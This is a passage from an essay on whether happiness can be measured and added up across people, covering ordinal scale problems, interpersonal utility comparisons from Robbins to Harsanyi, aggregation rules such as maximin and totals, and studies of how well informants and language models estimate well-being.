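Group B looks happier, and a common statistical method gives the same result. The method treats each answer as covering a range of happiness, sets the boundaries between the three ranges at 0 and 1, and assumes that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. The percentages then imply averages of 0.50 for group A and 0.60 for group B.

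They also imply that happiness is more spread out in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.68 against 0.59, so below about the 13th percentile, people in group B are less happy than people at the same percentile in group A. If differences near the bottom matter enough, they can outweigh group B's advantage everywhere else.

Bond and Lang therefore replace each person's happiness x with −e^(−cx), where c is a positive number. Everyone stays in the same order, but the differences at the bottom become larger. For a group with average m and standard deviation s, the new average is

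−e^(−cm + c²s²/2)

With c = 2, this gives about −0.75 for group A and −0.77 for group B, so group A is now happier on average. The survey answers fit both scales equally well. The argument would hold even if everyone understood the question and reported their happiness perfectly.

In this example, we have to stretch the scale until c reaches about 1.75 before group A overtakes group B. On that scale, a small improvement in someone's happiness counts nearly six times as much as the same improvement for a person one unit higher up, where a unit is the whole width of "pretty happy". That is a large difference but not an absurd one, since a little relief may mean far more to someone in despair than to someone who is already doing fine.

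The published version, *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019), reports that plausible transformations reverse standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research. A companion paper of replications, also titled *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, tests findings including comparisons of happiness between countries and the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness.

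One way around this problem is to compare medians. The median person is the one in the middle, and stretching the scale doesn't change who that is. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that many earlier results still hold if we read them as claims about medians. In the example above, group B's median stays higher on every scale. But medians don't help JEREMY, which needs a total. Three people at 0, 5 and 6 have a higher median than three people at 4 but a lower total, 11 compared with 12.

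*Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) shows that, under certain conditions, ordinary statistical analysis of survey answers about happiness can reveal something about the average effect of, say, a higher income, even though it can't rank groups by their average happiness.

The most ambitious reply is that the numbers people give are more evenly spaced than critics suppose. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for 20 to 34 years. It compared how satisfied people were with their home, partner, job or health in one year with whether they moved, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of economic and social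 facts, such as income, education and marital status. The margins were often small. For moving house in Germany, the two models explained 9.1 and 8.9 per cent of the variation.

The shape of the relationship matters more for the dispute. With each step up in satisfaction, the chance of leaving fell by a fairly similar amount, so the graphs were close to straight lines. Kaiser and Oswald admit there was some curvature, especially for separations in the United Kingdom. Still, if going from 3 to 4 reduces people's chance of quitting their jobs by about as much as going from 7 to 8, it's natural to think the two steps are about equal.

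This follows only if quitting responds evenly to satisfaction. Suppose that people who answer 1, 2 and 3 really have satisfaction levels of 1, 4 and 9, and that the chance of quitting falls linearly with the square root of satisfaction. The graph would still be a straight line, because the two distortions cancel. Bond and Lang make a similar point about test scores, which are linked to later wages even though they only rank pupils. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if distortions cancelled for both jobs and homes, and in three countries. I think the evidence makes very uneven spacing less likely for this kind of satisfaction, though it doesn't establish a unit. It also concerns satisfaction with parts of life, not the momentary pleasure that JEREMY is supposed to add up.

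A simpler reason to expect roughly equal steps is that, for someone who wants to be understood, the obvious way to use a scale from 0 to 10 is to space the numbers evenly, like the marks on a ruler. But to read several people's answers as amounts, we also need them to use the scale in the same way, which is a separate problem. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) continues the dispute with a systematic study of scale transformations that covers many recent surveys. Some of these surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, and others ask them to place themselves on a ladder between the worst and the best possible life.

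For a single decision, the host could ask Ann directly whether an hour of the party would be worth more to her than two and a quarter hours of the dinner. It's an odd question, but her answer would provide the information about the unit that the program is missing.

### Four ways to measure happiness in practice

Psychologists have several substitutes for the hedonimeter. The table compares four of them, leaving aside software that estimates mood from what people write.

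| Method | What it records | How it deals with time | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompts | feeling at the moment of the prompt | averages many moments | missed prompts; rare events |
| Day reconstruction | remembered feeling in each part of the previous day | weights each part by its length | memory within each part |
| Life-satisfaction question | a judgement of life as a whole | leaves it to the person | shifting standards; no clear zero |
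| Physiological signals | facial movements, signs of stress and so on | can be continuous | uncertain link to feeling |

Repeated prompts come closest to Edgeworth's idea. A phone or beeper goes off at various times of day, and the person records how she feels. This largely avoids errors of memory. In several of the experiments that Kahneman and colleagues review, reporting feelings during an episode had little or no effect on how people judged it later, which is some evidence that constant questions don't change the experience itself. A more serious problem is that people may ignore a prompt when they are driving, arguing or enjoying themselves too much to stop, so the missing moments may differ from the recorded ones. Short events are also easy to miss. If someone cries for ten minutes in a sixteen-hour day, six random prompts have only about a 6 per cent chance of catching it.

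Day reconstruction is less disruptive. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as the journey to work or dinner, and say how long each lasted and how they felt. Multiplying each rating by its duration and adding the results gives an approximate area. Half an hour of commuting at −2, eight hours of work at 1 and two hours of dinner at 4 come to −1 + 8 + 8 = 15. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) considered whether economists could use the method to value policies instead of asking people about their preferences. The method asks for durations, so people can't neglect them altogether. But they still have to remember how each episode felt, and they may rate a long dinner with a bad ending too low.

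Life-satisfaction questions are much cheaper, and people seem to find them easy. In the surveys that Kaiser and Oswald used, only about 2 per cent of people on average failed to answer such questions. But a person who answers 7 decides for herself how much her childhood or last week should count, rather than averaging her moments. Her mood and the previous question may also influence her answer. Zero on the ladder stands for the worst possible life, not a neutral one, so a machine can't determine from a rating of 3 whether that life contains more good than bad.

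Researchers can measure physiological signals without asking Ann anything. Cameras can pick up subtle facial expressions, and other sensors can detect signs of stress. But a racing heart may mean that she is delighted or terrified. Kahneman and colleagues note that such measures agree only imperfectly with each other and with what people report, and they suggest relying on what the measures have in common. To learn which signals go with pleasure, researchers have to compare them with people's reports. Kaiser and Oswald point out that anyone who claims to have found happiness in the brain or the bloodstream has already assumed that the reported numbers mean something. Doubts about the spacing of Ann's answers therefore also apply to any sensor calibrated against those answers.

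## Comparing and combining the happiness of different people

Suppose a town can afford only one of two projects. One would raise Ann's happiness from 6 to 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and leave Ben at 5. The other would raise Ben's from 5 to 6 and leave Ann at 6. Ann's project would add two points and Ben's only one, so Ann's gives the higher total. But if one of Ben's points represents more happiness than two of Ann's, his project would produce more happiness.

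Even if Ann and Ben each space their own numbers evenly, we don't know how large his steps are compared with hers. We can't settle this from their behaviour either. Ben may offer £50 towards his project while Ann offers £20 towards hers, but that may only be because he is richer. Bentham saw the difficulty, although his own procedure adds up everyone's balances. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) quotes his remark about adding different people's happiness: "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

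Ann's and Ben's happiness can be added even if their scales don't match in every way. The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, separates comparisons of levels ("Ben is less happy than Ann") from comparisons of differences ("Ben would gain less than Ann"). Comparing totals for a fixed group of people requires only the differences. If Ben always reports three points too few, his gain is still one point. To help whoever is worst off, the town would also need to compare levels, because it would have to know whether Ben's 5 is really below Ann's 6.

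### Robbins's scepticism

In the early twentieth century, many English economists argued that moving money from rich to poor raises total happiness. They reasoned that the more someone has of a thing, the less she values another unit of it, so a pound should mean less to a rich person than to a poor one. The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) replied that the premise about valuing another unit applies only to one person at a time. It implies that Ann values her hundredth pound less than her tenth, but not that she values it less than Ben values his tenth.

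Robbins argued that we can find out which of two goods Ann prefers by asking her or watching what she chooses, but we can't find out whether she gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than Ben gets from £2,000. Each may claim to get more, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. If a visitor from another civilisation claimed that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower one, Robbins thought we could call the claim hateful but could not refute it. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is a convention we can defend on moral or practical grounds but not scientific ones.

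This standard of proof is so high that Ann can't meet it even to show that Ben feels anything. Most of us are confident that a man with a broken leg is in more pain than a man with a mild itch, and we have good evidence from their behaviour and the similarity of their nervous systems. So some comparisons between people seem reliable. But the choice between Ann and Ben depends on whether a ratio is above or below two, and that kind of evidence may be far too imprecise to settle it.

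Economists have not always acted on their doubts about comparing different people's utility. Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, points out that they rejected such comparisons in theory but accepted policies such as progressive taxation. In a later comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (included in a 1997 book), Robbins wrote that his disagreement with a fellow economist had very slender practical implications.

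### Imagining oneself in another person's place

*Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) gives the best-known argument for adding people's utilities. The argument starts from choices under risk. If Ann is indifferent between getting 7 for certain and an even chance of 6 or 8, the step from 6 to 7 is as large for her as the step from 7 to 8. Harsanyi then required society's preferences to meet the same consistency conditions as an individual's, and society to be indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

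The proof doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility should get. If all of Ann's numbers were doubled, they would describe her choices equally well, so we can't tell from her choices how much one of her points should count relative to one of Ben's. Treating people symmetrically means giving their utilities equal weight, but this only helps once those utilities are in the same unit.

To find the unit, Harsanyi relied on something we do every day. Someone who can't use a ticket to a Mozart concert may ask which friend would enjoy it most. To answer well, she has to imagine being each friend with that friend's tastes, since her own love of Mozart is irrelevant. Harsanyi wrote this as

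utility of person i in position A = V(A, Rᵢ)

where A is everything available to the person and Rᵢ lists the personal characteristics that shape his or her tastes, including genes, education and experience. Since all the differences between people are in R, the function V is the same for everyone. Harsanyi admitted that we know little about V and will make significant mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but he denied that this makes the comparisons meaningless. He did allow that some may be beyond us, such as how much the admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art really enjoy it.

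The philosopher Daniel Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asked whose preferences V is supposed to describe. Suppose V ranks being Ann with her project above being Ben with his. A bystander's preference can't make this true, because whether Ann is better off doesn't depend on what bystanders like. A bystander might prefer to be Ben because his life is nobler, even if Ann is better off. If the bystander prefers to be Ann because she is better off, the preference depends on the judgement that she is better off and can't be the basis for it. Psychology may explain how people come to have their tastes, but Hausman found no evidence that could connect everyone's tastes to one impersonal measure.

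He was arguing against the view that well-being consists in getting what one wants. His objection is less damaging if happiness is a feeling, because V can then describe how good people feel, which doesn't depend on a bystander's preferences. But a hedonist faces the problem Robbins raised, that nobody can directly observe how strong Ben's feelings are.

### Three ways to find a common unit

The simplest proposal is to rescale everyone's answers to the same range, with 0 for the worst and 1 for the best. Suppose Ann's answers could range from 2 to 10 and Ben's only from 4 to 7. Ann's project would raise her answer by 2 points, which is 2/8 = 0.25 of her range. Ben's would raise his by 1 point, which is 1/3 ≈ 0.33 of his range, so his project ranks higher.

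This zero-one rule assumes that everyone's best is equally good and everyone's worst equally bad. Hausman argued that anyone who equates well-being with satisfied preferences has to accept the rule, if preferences have a top and a bottom. On that view, if none of Ann's preferences and none of Ben's are satisfied, neither person can be worse off than the other. But the rule has the odd result that someone who learns to imagine greater bliss counts as worse off than before, because the top of her scale has risen. Hausman took this as a reason to reject the preference view. Weintraub, in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that Hausman's case for the rule fails, and that his demand for ethically acceptable comparisons would also undermine other plausible accounts of what is good for people.

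If happiness is a feeling, there is less reason to accept the rule. Ben may report a narrow range because his joys and miseries are milder than Ann's, and stretching his scale would then exaggerate them. In an online discussion of Hausman's paper, one commenter objected that the rule would count a bacterium's move from its worst to its best state as equal to a human's.

A second proposal is to count Edgeworth's smallest noticeable steps and give each step the same value whoever feels it. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng uses this idea to defend comparisons between people. If Ann's gain covered four noticeable steps and Ben's five, the town should choose Ben's project. This unit is attractive partly because researchers could at least try to measure it.

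The proposal assumes that people who notice more steps also feel more. Suppose two women go from the same dull mood to the same good one, but one has meditated for years and can distinguish twice as many moods in between. Counting steps gives the meditator twice the gain in happiness, although both women feel the same before and after. Similarly, a wine taster can distinguish wines that taste the same to most people, but we don't assume that the taster enjoys every glass more.

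The third proposal is to ask everyone the same test questions and see how they use the scale. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked about 3,350 Americans 18 such questions, along with 33 about their own well-being. People answered on a slider from 0 to 100. Nine of the test questions were visual, such as how dark a circle is or how curvy a line is. The other nine asked people to rate a described situation, such as having a certain ability to remember things. The right answer to each test question was meant to be the same for everyone, so any differences should come from how people use the slider.

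They describe each person's habits with two numbers, a "shifter" for how high the answers are and a "stretcher" for how spread out they are. Suppose Ann rates three circles 20, 50 and 80, and Ben rates the same circles 40, 50 and 60. Ben uses a third of Ann's range, so one of his points equals three of hers. If he rates happiness the same way, his move from 5 to 6 is a move from 5 to 8 on Ann's scale, so his project wins.

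After correcting for these habits and for random errors, Benjamin and colleagues found less than half as much variation in well-being between people. The correction barely changed how life satisfaction was related to age, income and similar facts, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied a related habit, using only a few of the numbers on the scale. Education predicts who does this, as does income to a lesser extent, so the habit biases estimates of how much schooling and money matter for happiness.

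The method assumes that people are all rating the same thing, and that they use the slider for happiness as they do for the test questions. It is hard to satisfy both assumptions, because people may imagine a described situation differently, for instance by filling in the gaps from their own lives, while a visual question about a circle avoids most of that problem but has little to do with happiness. People's average ratings of their own well-being had a correlation of only 0.12 with their average ratings of the visual questions, compared with 0.39 for the described situations, though real differences in well-being also lower these figures. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that general habits account for about three fifths of the differences in how people use scales, and the rest depends on the subject of the question.

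The correction is also unreliable for individuals with only a few test questions, so Benjamin and colleagues use it to adjust averages and other statistics for groups. One of the two expert reviewers in The Unjournal's *Evaluation package* adds that it isn't clear how well the correction works with only two or three questions, which is all that most surveys have room for. The town therefore couldn't rely on three circles to choose between Ann and Ben.

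Even a perfect correction would leave part of Robbins's question open. The slider's end labels were "lowest level possible" and "highest level possible". Circles can show that Ben avoids the ends, but not whether the greatest happiness he can imagine is as intense as the greatest Ann can imagine. Benjamin and colleagues say that a common scale is necessary but not sufficient for comparing the welfare of groups.

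Uneven spacing adds to the uncertainty. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* replicated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. Mildly uneven spacing rarely changed whether something appeared to raise or lower well-being, but it made the relative sizes of the effects unreliable. The town needs those relative sizes because both projects do some good.

### What a machine could add

A machine could have far more data than any town council on how people with different genes, upbringings and incomes respond to things, so it could probably estimate Harsanyi's V better. It could also treat everyone's answers the same way, whereas council members might take a friend's complaints more seriously than a stranger's.

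Current language models tend to weigh some people's lives more than others', and their ratings can also vary with the scale and language used. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as running it from −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, moved scores by about a tenth of the range on average and put about 20 per cent of texts in a different category (low, middle or high). Detailed scoring instructions didn't help. None of the tasks involved rating happiness, but a designer would be wise to use one scale throughout. Ratings on the same scale may still differ between languages. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that models rated public figures more positively on average in Arabic and Chinese than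 in other languages. The title of *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) suggests that models may also make people's well-being look more similar than it is.

Better models may overcome these faults, but they would still lack the training data to learn how many of Ann's points one of Ben's is worth. They would need examples in which somebody already knew the answer, and nobody has any. The designer would have to supply a rule instead, such as that people who behave alike and have similar brains feel alike. This is sensible, and we all rely on something like it. If Ben's brain were an exact copy of Ann's, it would be strange to insist that his joys were ten times stronger. But the less alike two people are, the more the answer depends on which similarities the designer counts.

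AI developers already face a version of this problem. They commonly train language models on human feedback, showing people two responses and asking which is better. A second model learns to predict these choices and gives every response a score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that when people disagree, such scores can act as a hidden rule for combining their preferences. Suppose six people slightly prefer the first response and would each gain one unit of happiness from it, while four strongly prefer the second and would each lose three units from the first. The first response wins the vote six to four, but it lowers total happiness by six units (6 − 12 = −6).

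One remedy is to ask how strongly people feel. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, collected over 25,000 judgements of how much a person would pay for a better response. To make the amounts comparable, they divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This resembles stretching everyone's scale to the same range, and it assumes that a typical difference matters equally to everyone. Whitfill and Slocum don't need to settle whether it does, because they aim to satisfy the developer's preferences and don't claim to combine different people's. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) does aim to combine them, and it cites Harsanyi's theorem in support of adding users' utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that any comparison between people needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide.

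Humans can't prove how many of Ann's points one of Ben's is worth either, so an AI is at no disadvantage to the council here. It might help most by showing how much the result depends on the ratio assumed. It could report that Ben's project wins if one of his points is worth more than two of Ann's, and then work out the ratio that each method implies.

### Totals, averages and extra weight for the worse off

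Even with a common scale, the town needs a rule for combining the scores. According to *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), most attempts to combine people's values in AI have used some form of sum or a majority vote. The table applies five rules to the two projects, assuming the scores are accurate.

| Rule | Ann's project (Ann 8, Ben 5) | Ben's project (Ann 6, Ben 6) | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
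| Total | 13 | 12 | Ann's |
| Average | 6.5 | 6 | Ann's |
| Sum of square roots | 5.06 | 4.90 | Ann's |
| Product | 40 | 36 | Ann's |
| Lowest score | 5 | 6 | Ben's |

Taking square roots is one way to give extra weight to the worse off, because raising someone's happiness from 1 to 2 then adds more than raising it from 8 to 9. In this case, the extra weight isn't enough to change the choice. The last rule, often called maximin, is based only on the worst-off person. Harsanyi associates it with the American philosopher John Rawls.

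An advantage of multiplying scores is that they don't need a common unit. If each of Ben's points is worth two of Ann's, his scores double under both projects and the products become 80 and 72, so the order stays the same. But we do need to know where each person's zero is. If Ben's true zero is at 4 on his scale, his scores become 1 and 2, the products are 8 and 12, and his project wins. Multiplying also fails when people are below zero, because the product of two negative scores is positive.

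Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets far more happiness from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. Suppose the monster has a happiness score of 100 and each of its neighbours has a score of 6. Each meal it takes from a neighbour lowers the neighbour's score by one point and raises the monster's by ten. The total rises by nine each time, and the average rises too, so maximising either one would require the neighbours to keep feeding the monster.

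Giving extra weight to the worse off protects the neighbours only if the weight is large enough. With square roots, the monster's gain from the first meal is √110 − √100 ≈ 0.49 and the neighbour's loss is √6 − √5 ≈ 0.21, so the monster still gets the meal. With logarithms, which favour the worse off more strongly, the gain is about 0.10 and the loss about 0.18, so the neighbour keeps it. But if the monster gained 25 points from the meal, it would get the meal even with logarithms. Maximin protects the neighbours however much the monster enjoys its food. But if the monster were more miserable than anyone else, maximin would give it every meal, even if each one helped it only slightly.

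A utilitarian can reply that we have no real idea what being at 100 is like, and are probably picturing a greedy human being. This reply has some force, since we have never met a creature with such feelings. But Robbins's visitor makes the same kind of claim for his caste, and the town would need some way to answer him. The zero-one rule gives everyone the same range by definition, so it would reject his claim even if it were true.

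The monster doesn't help us choose between the total and the average, because they always rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is fixed. They can disagree when a choice affects how many people exist. Derek Parfit's most famous example compares a large population of very happy people with a vast one whose lives are only just worth living. If ten billion people are at 8, where 0 is neutral, their total is 80 billion. A trillion people at 0.1 have a total of 100 billion, so the second world is better if we judge by the total. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Giving extra weight to the worse off makes it easier to reach. The second world needs more than 800 billion people to have the higher total, but only about 90 billion if we add up the square roots of people's happiness instead.

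Using the average avoids this result, since 8 is much higher than 0.1, but it has other problems. Adding someone at 7 to the happy world lowers its average, so her existence counts as a loss even though she enjoys her life and harms nobody. In a world where everyone is in agony at −8, adding an equal number of people at −6 raises the average to −7, but it is hard to believe that creating more people in agony makes a world better.

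Another option is to subtract a fixed amount from every life, say 2 points, before adding. The ten billion then have a total of 60 billion and the trillion have a large negative total, so the happy world ranks higher. But a life at 1 now counts as −1, so adding thirteen mildly happy people (−13) ranks as worse than adding one person in agony at −10, who now counts as −12. Some utilitarians instead accept Parfit's conclusion, arguing that nobody can picture a trillion lives and that we underrate a life that is just worth living. That may be the least bad answer, but a town council might reasonably want to know whether its computer's calculations assume it.

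### Whose happiness counts

Each of these rules needs a list of the people, or other beings, it applies to. JEREMY's user typed in the names. AI systems trained on human feedback also have such a list, even if nobody wrote it down, because the feedback comes from what *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026) calls a small subset of evaluators.

Future people may greatly outnumber everyone alive now, so including them could easily reverse a decision about, say, pollution. The problem of units is harder for animals, because they can't answer rating questions such as how dark a circle is. Before including artificial minds, a designer would need to know whether they feel anything. The philosophers Bob Fischer and Jeff Sebo, in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, consider comparisons between humans and AI systems important and difficult but potentially tractable.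 Kim (2025), in *Aggregation, trade-offs, and uncertainties in AI wellbeing*, examines several ways of combining human and AI well-being, including giving them equal weight.

Leaving out the difficult cases doesn't avoid this choice. If the host serves roast chicken at the quiet dinner and includes only Ann and Ben in the calculation, the hen's happiness gets a weight of zero.

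## How accurately people and AI systems judge happiness

A machine that replaced JEREMY's user would have to estimate how Ann and Ben feel or will feel. Researchers usually judge the accuracy of such estimates by how closely they match self-reports, which are people's own answers to questions about their happiness.

### Friends and relatives

The obvious human judge to compare with an AI is someone who knows the person well. Psychologists call this judge's assessment an informant rating. Across 44 samples totalling 8,897 people, informant ratings and self-reports have an average correlation of 0.42, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

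Squaring 0.42 gives about 0.18, so the two sets of ratings share about 18 per cent of their variance (a measure of how much scores differ between people). Suppose that both sets of ratings average 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and Ben's sister gives him a 9. She has rated him 2 standard deviations above average, but the best guess is that he will rate himself only 0.42 × 2 = 0.84 standard deviations above average, at about 7.3. That guess will typically be off by about 1.4 points, compared with 1.5 if we knew nothing about Ben.

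Informants' ratings look a little more accurate if we only want to know which of two people is happier. If ratings follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, their informants will put them in the same order as their own answers about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Agreement is highest for life satisfaction and general happiness, lower for pleasant moods, and lowest for unpleasant moods, perhaps because people hide them. It is also higher for older people, for questionnaires with several questions, and when several informants rate the same person, because some of their individual errors cancel out. JEREMY's user makes a single guess about each person and so has few of these advantages.

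### Forecasting one's own happiness

Ann may also misjudge how much she will enjoy the party, because people make systematic mistakes about their own future happiness. Psychologists have often asked people how they would feel after some event and compared the answers with how people felt when it happened. They have typically found that people expect events to affect them more than the events do. Critics object that the question itself may cause the exaggeration. Someone asked how a break-up would affect her will think about the break-up and forget that she will also have a job and a dog.

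Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, avoided this problem by using a long-running German survey that never asked people to forecast the effect of any particular event. Each year from 1991 to 2004, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. For people who had recently been through a major event, the researchers compared the forecast each person made in the first interview after the event with the satisfaction that person reported five years later.

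The table shows the results in points on the 0 to 10 scale. The first three columns of numbers are changes from people's own level more than three years before the event. The last column is the forecast minus the outcome, so a negative number means people were too pessimistic.

| Event | Satisfaction in the first year | Forecast for five years later | Satisfaction five years later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
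| Death of a spouse | −1.24 | −0.62 | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Unemployment after a plant closed | −1.08 | −0.63 | −0.14 | −0.49 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Separation | −0.60 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Divorce | −0.27 | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.14 |

Widows and widowers made the largest mistake, expecting to be more than half a point below their old level after five years when on average they had returned to it. People who lost their jobs or became disabled recovered only partly, but still more than they had expected. Gloomy people might be more likely to lose their jobs, which would make unemployment look like the cause of their gloomy forecasts. The researchers therefore looked separately at plant closures, in which cheerful people lose their jobs too. Among people who lost their jobs this way,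 the error was more than twice as large.

The evidence on happier events is weaker. Newly married people were slightly too optimistic, but this error shrank to about a third when the researchers included only people for whom they had both a forecast and an outcome. They found no reliable error for separation and divorce.

A simple equation describes the mistake:

forecast = (1 − α) × later satisfaction + α × present satisfaction

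If α is 0, the forecast is exactly right, and if α is 1, people expect to feel just as they do now. For the death of a spouse, α is 0.50, so the forecast is halfway between how people feel now and how they will actually feel. α is 0.33 for unemployment, 0.56 for disability and 0.48 for marriage.

A widow may underestimate how much better she will feel because she doesn't expect to find a new partner, or because she doesn't expect to feel better without one. To separate these explanations, Odermatt and Stutzer looked at people who were still widowed or disabled five years later. They found errors of similar size, so unexpected changes in circumstances can't be the whole explanation. Some of the newly widowed may also have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that they expected to be fine. People made all the forecasts after the event, so the study doesn't show how well they foresee the effect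 of a bereavement before it happens.

A machine could use these results to improve on people's own forecasts, because the errors run in a predictable direction. In the German survey, newly widowed people forecast an average satisfaction of 5.80 for five years later, but the actual average was 6.84. This gap is larger than the 0.63 in the table because it includes the pessimism that older people tend to show whether or not they have been widowed. A program that added one point to every newly widowed person's forecast would have been much closer on average, without using any other information about grief. It would still have been wrong about many individuals, as their own forecasts were.

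### Judging from what people write

The first programs that judged happiness from text mostly counted words. They had lists of cheerful and gloomy words, and gave a text a higher score if it had more cheerful ones. This works up to a point, but such a program treats "great" the same whether someone feels great or has suffered a great loss.

Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, represent a word differently depending on the words around it. Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022), in *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, tested how much this helps in measuring well-being from text. They asked 608 people to describe their satisfaction with life and their harmony in life, in lists of single words and in ordinary prose. The participants then filled in standard questionnaires on both. The researchers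 trained a statistical model to predict the questionnaire scores from an early transformer's representation of the descriptions, and tested it on people whose data hadn't been used in training.

When the model used all of a person's answers, its predictions correlated at 0.80 with life satisfaction and 0.85 with harmony. Context helped mainly with prose. From people's prose about their satisfaction, the transformer reached a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.46 for an older method that ignores word order. For lists of single words, which provide little context, the two methods performed similarly, at 0.75 and 0.72.

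Kjell and colleagues describe these results as close to the theoretical upper limit. They reason that people's scores on the satisfaction questionnaire correlate at only about 0.83 when they fill it in twice, so no other method should be expected to agree with it much better than that. The limit is somewhat higher. Under the standard theory of measurement error, the ratings of a judge who knew everyone's true satisfaction would correlate with their scores at about 0.91, the square root of 0.83. The model's task was also easy in one respect, because people had just described their satisfaction in words and the model only had to turn the description into a number.

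The model also distinguished poorly between harmony and satisfaction. People's actual scores for the two had a correlation of 0.85, but the model's predicted scores had a correlation of 0.96. The model would probably give similar scores for both to someone who is satisfied with her life but not at peace with it.

Newer language models can estimate well-being without training on questionnaire scores. In *Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being*, GPT-4's estimates of life satisfaction from people's spoken or written answers had a correlation of 0.75 with their questionnaire scores. For autonomy, roughly how far people feel they run their own lives, the correlation was 0.49. Autonomy may have been harder to judge because people talked about it in more individual ways, while they talked about satisfaction in similar terms, such as good feelings and company.

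*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) comes closer to JEREMY's task because it concerns one occasion rather than a whole life. GPT-4.1 read comments by about 10,000 baseball fans on their day at a game and guessed how each fan had rated the day from 0 to 10. The guesses had a correlation of 0.82 with the real ratings, 67 per cent were within one point, and the average error was 1.29 points. Dimension Labs, whose software ran the analysis, produced the study, so independent confirmation would be useful.

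The guesses were also about one point too low on average. Many fans who had a good day wrote about the queues and the price of parking, even though the survey had just asked them to explain their rating. People tend to write about what stands out, and a pleasant afternoon may not seem worth mentioning. Adding a point to every guess would help with most fans but not with the unhappiest. The guesses were already 1.2 points too high for fans who rated the day 0, 1 or 2.

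### Judging from speech and interviews

In ordinary life people seldom explain how happy they are, so a machine may have to judge from what they say about other things. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2026) used recordings of 111 people in Scotland who spent a minute or two describing a typical day in the COVID-19 lockdown. Twelve language models read the transcripts and estimated each speaker's score on a questionnaire about autonomy, purpose, relationships and other aspects of psychological well-being. The highest statistically reliable correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.44. Nearly all the models also rated people lower than they rated themselves, some by more than 30 points on a scale from 18 to 126.

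The paper also reports a correlation of about 0.8 on most of the data, but this figure is misleading because the researchers left out the recordings where the model's estimate was furthest from the true score. Leaving out the largest errors makes any judge look more accurate. The researchers suggest that some recordings were too short to contain enough information, which is plausible, but testing this would mean leaving out the shortest recordings instead. Nobody could use this way of excluding recordings on a new speaker, because it requires already knowing the true score.

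Two systems can also be about equally accurate on average and still disagree about individuals. Lin (2026) tested this for depression in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*. Depression is not the same as unhappiness, but judging it raises the same difficulty. Lin combined 11 language models with different instructions and scoring methods to make 880 "raters", had them all judge the same 189 interviews, and compared their scores with a questionnaire the participants had filled in beforehand. A score of 10 or more out of 24 is a positive screen, which means the person may need further assessment.

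Of the 880 raters, 540 met a common standard of accuracy. A rater meets it by scoring a randomly chosen person who screened positive above a randomly chosen person who didn't at least 70 per cent of the time. Yet two of these 540 raters picked at random made opposite decisions on an average of 40 per cent of the participants, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins. Exactly half of the 880 raters screened one participant as positive, although that participant's symptoms were mild and well below the threshold.

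Most of the disagreement arose because some raters tended to give higher scores than others. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people almost equally well, but Qwen would flag 24 people in 100 and Mistral 80. When raters answered with letters, even just reversing the letters, so that "A" meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

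Lin used questionnaire scores from only 40 local participants to reset each rater's threshold so that the rater flagged about the right number of people. Disagreement fell from 40 to 20 per cent, and the share of correct decisions rose from 61 to 75 per cent. The original 61 per cent was very poor. Only 30 per cent of participants screened positive, so a rater that flagged nobody would have been right about 70 per cent of them, though it would have missed everyone above the threshold. The raters still disagreed about one person in five because they ranked people differently, which moving a threshold can't change.

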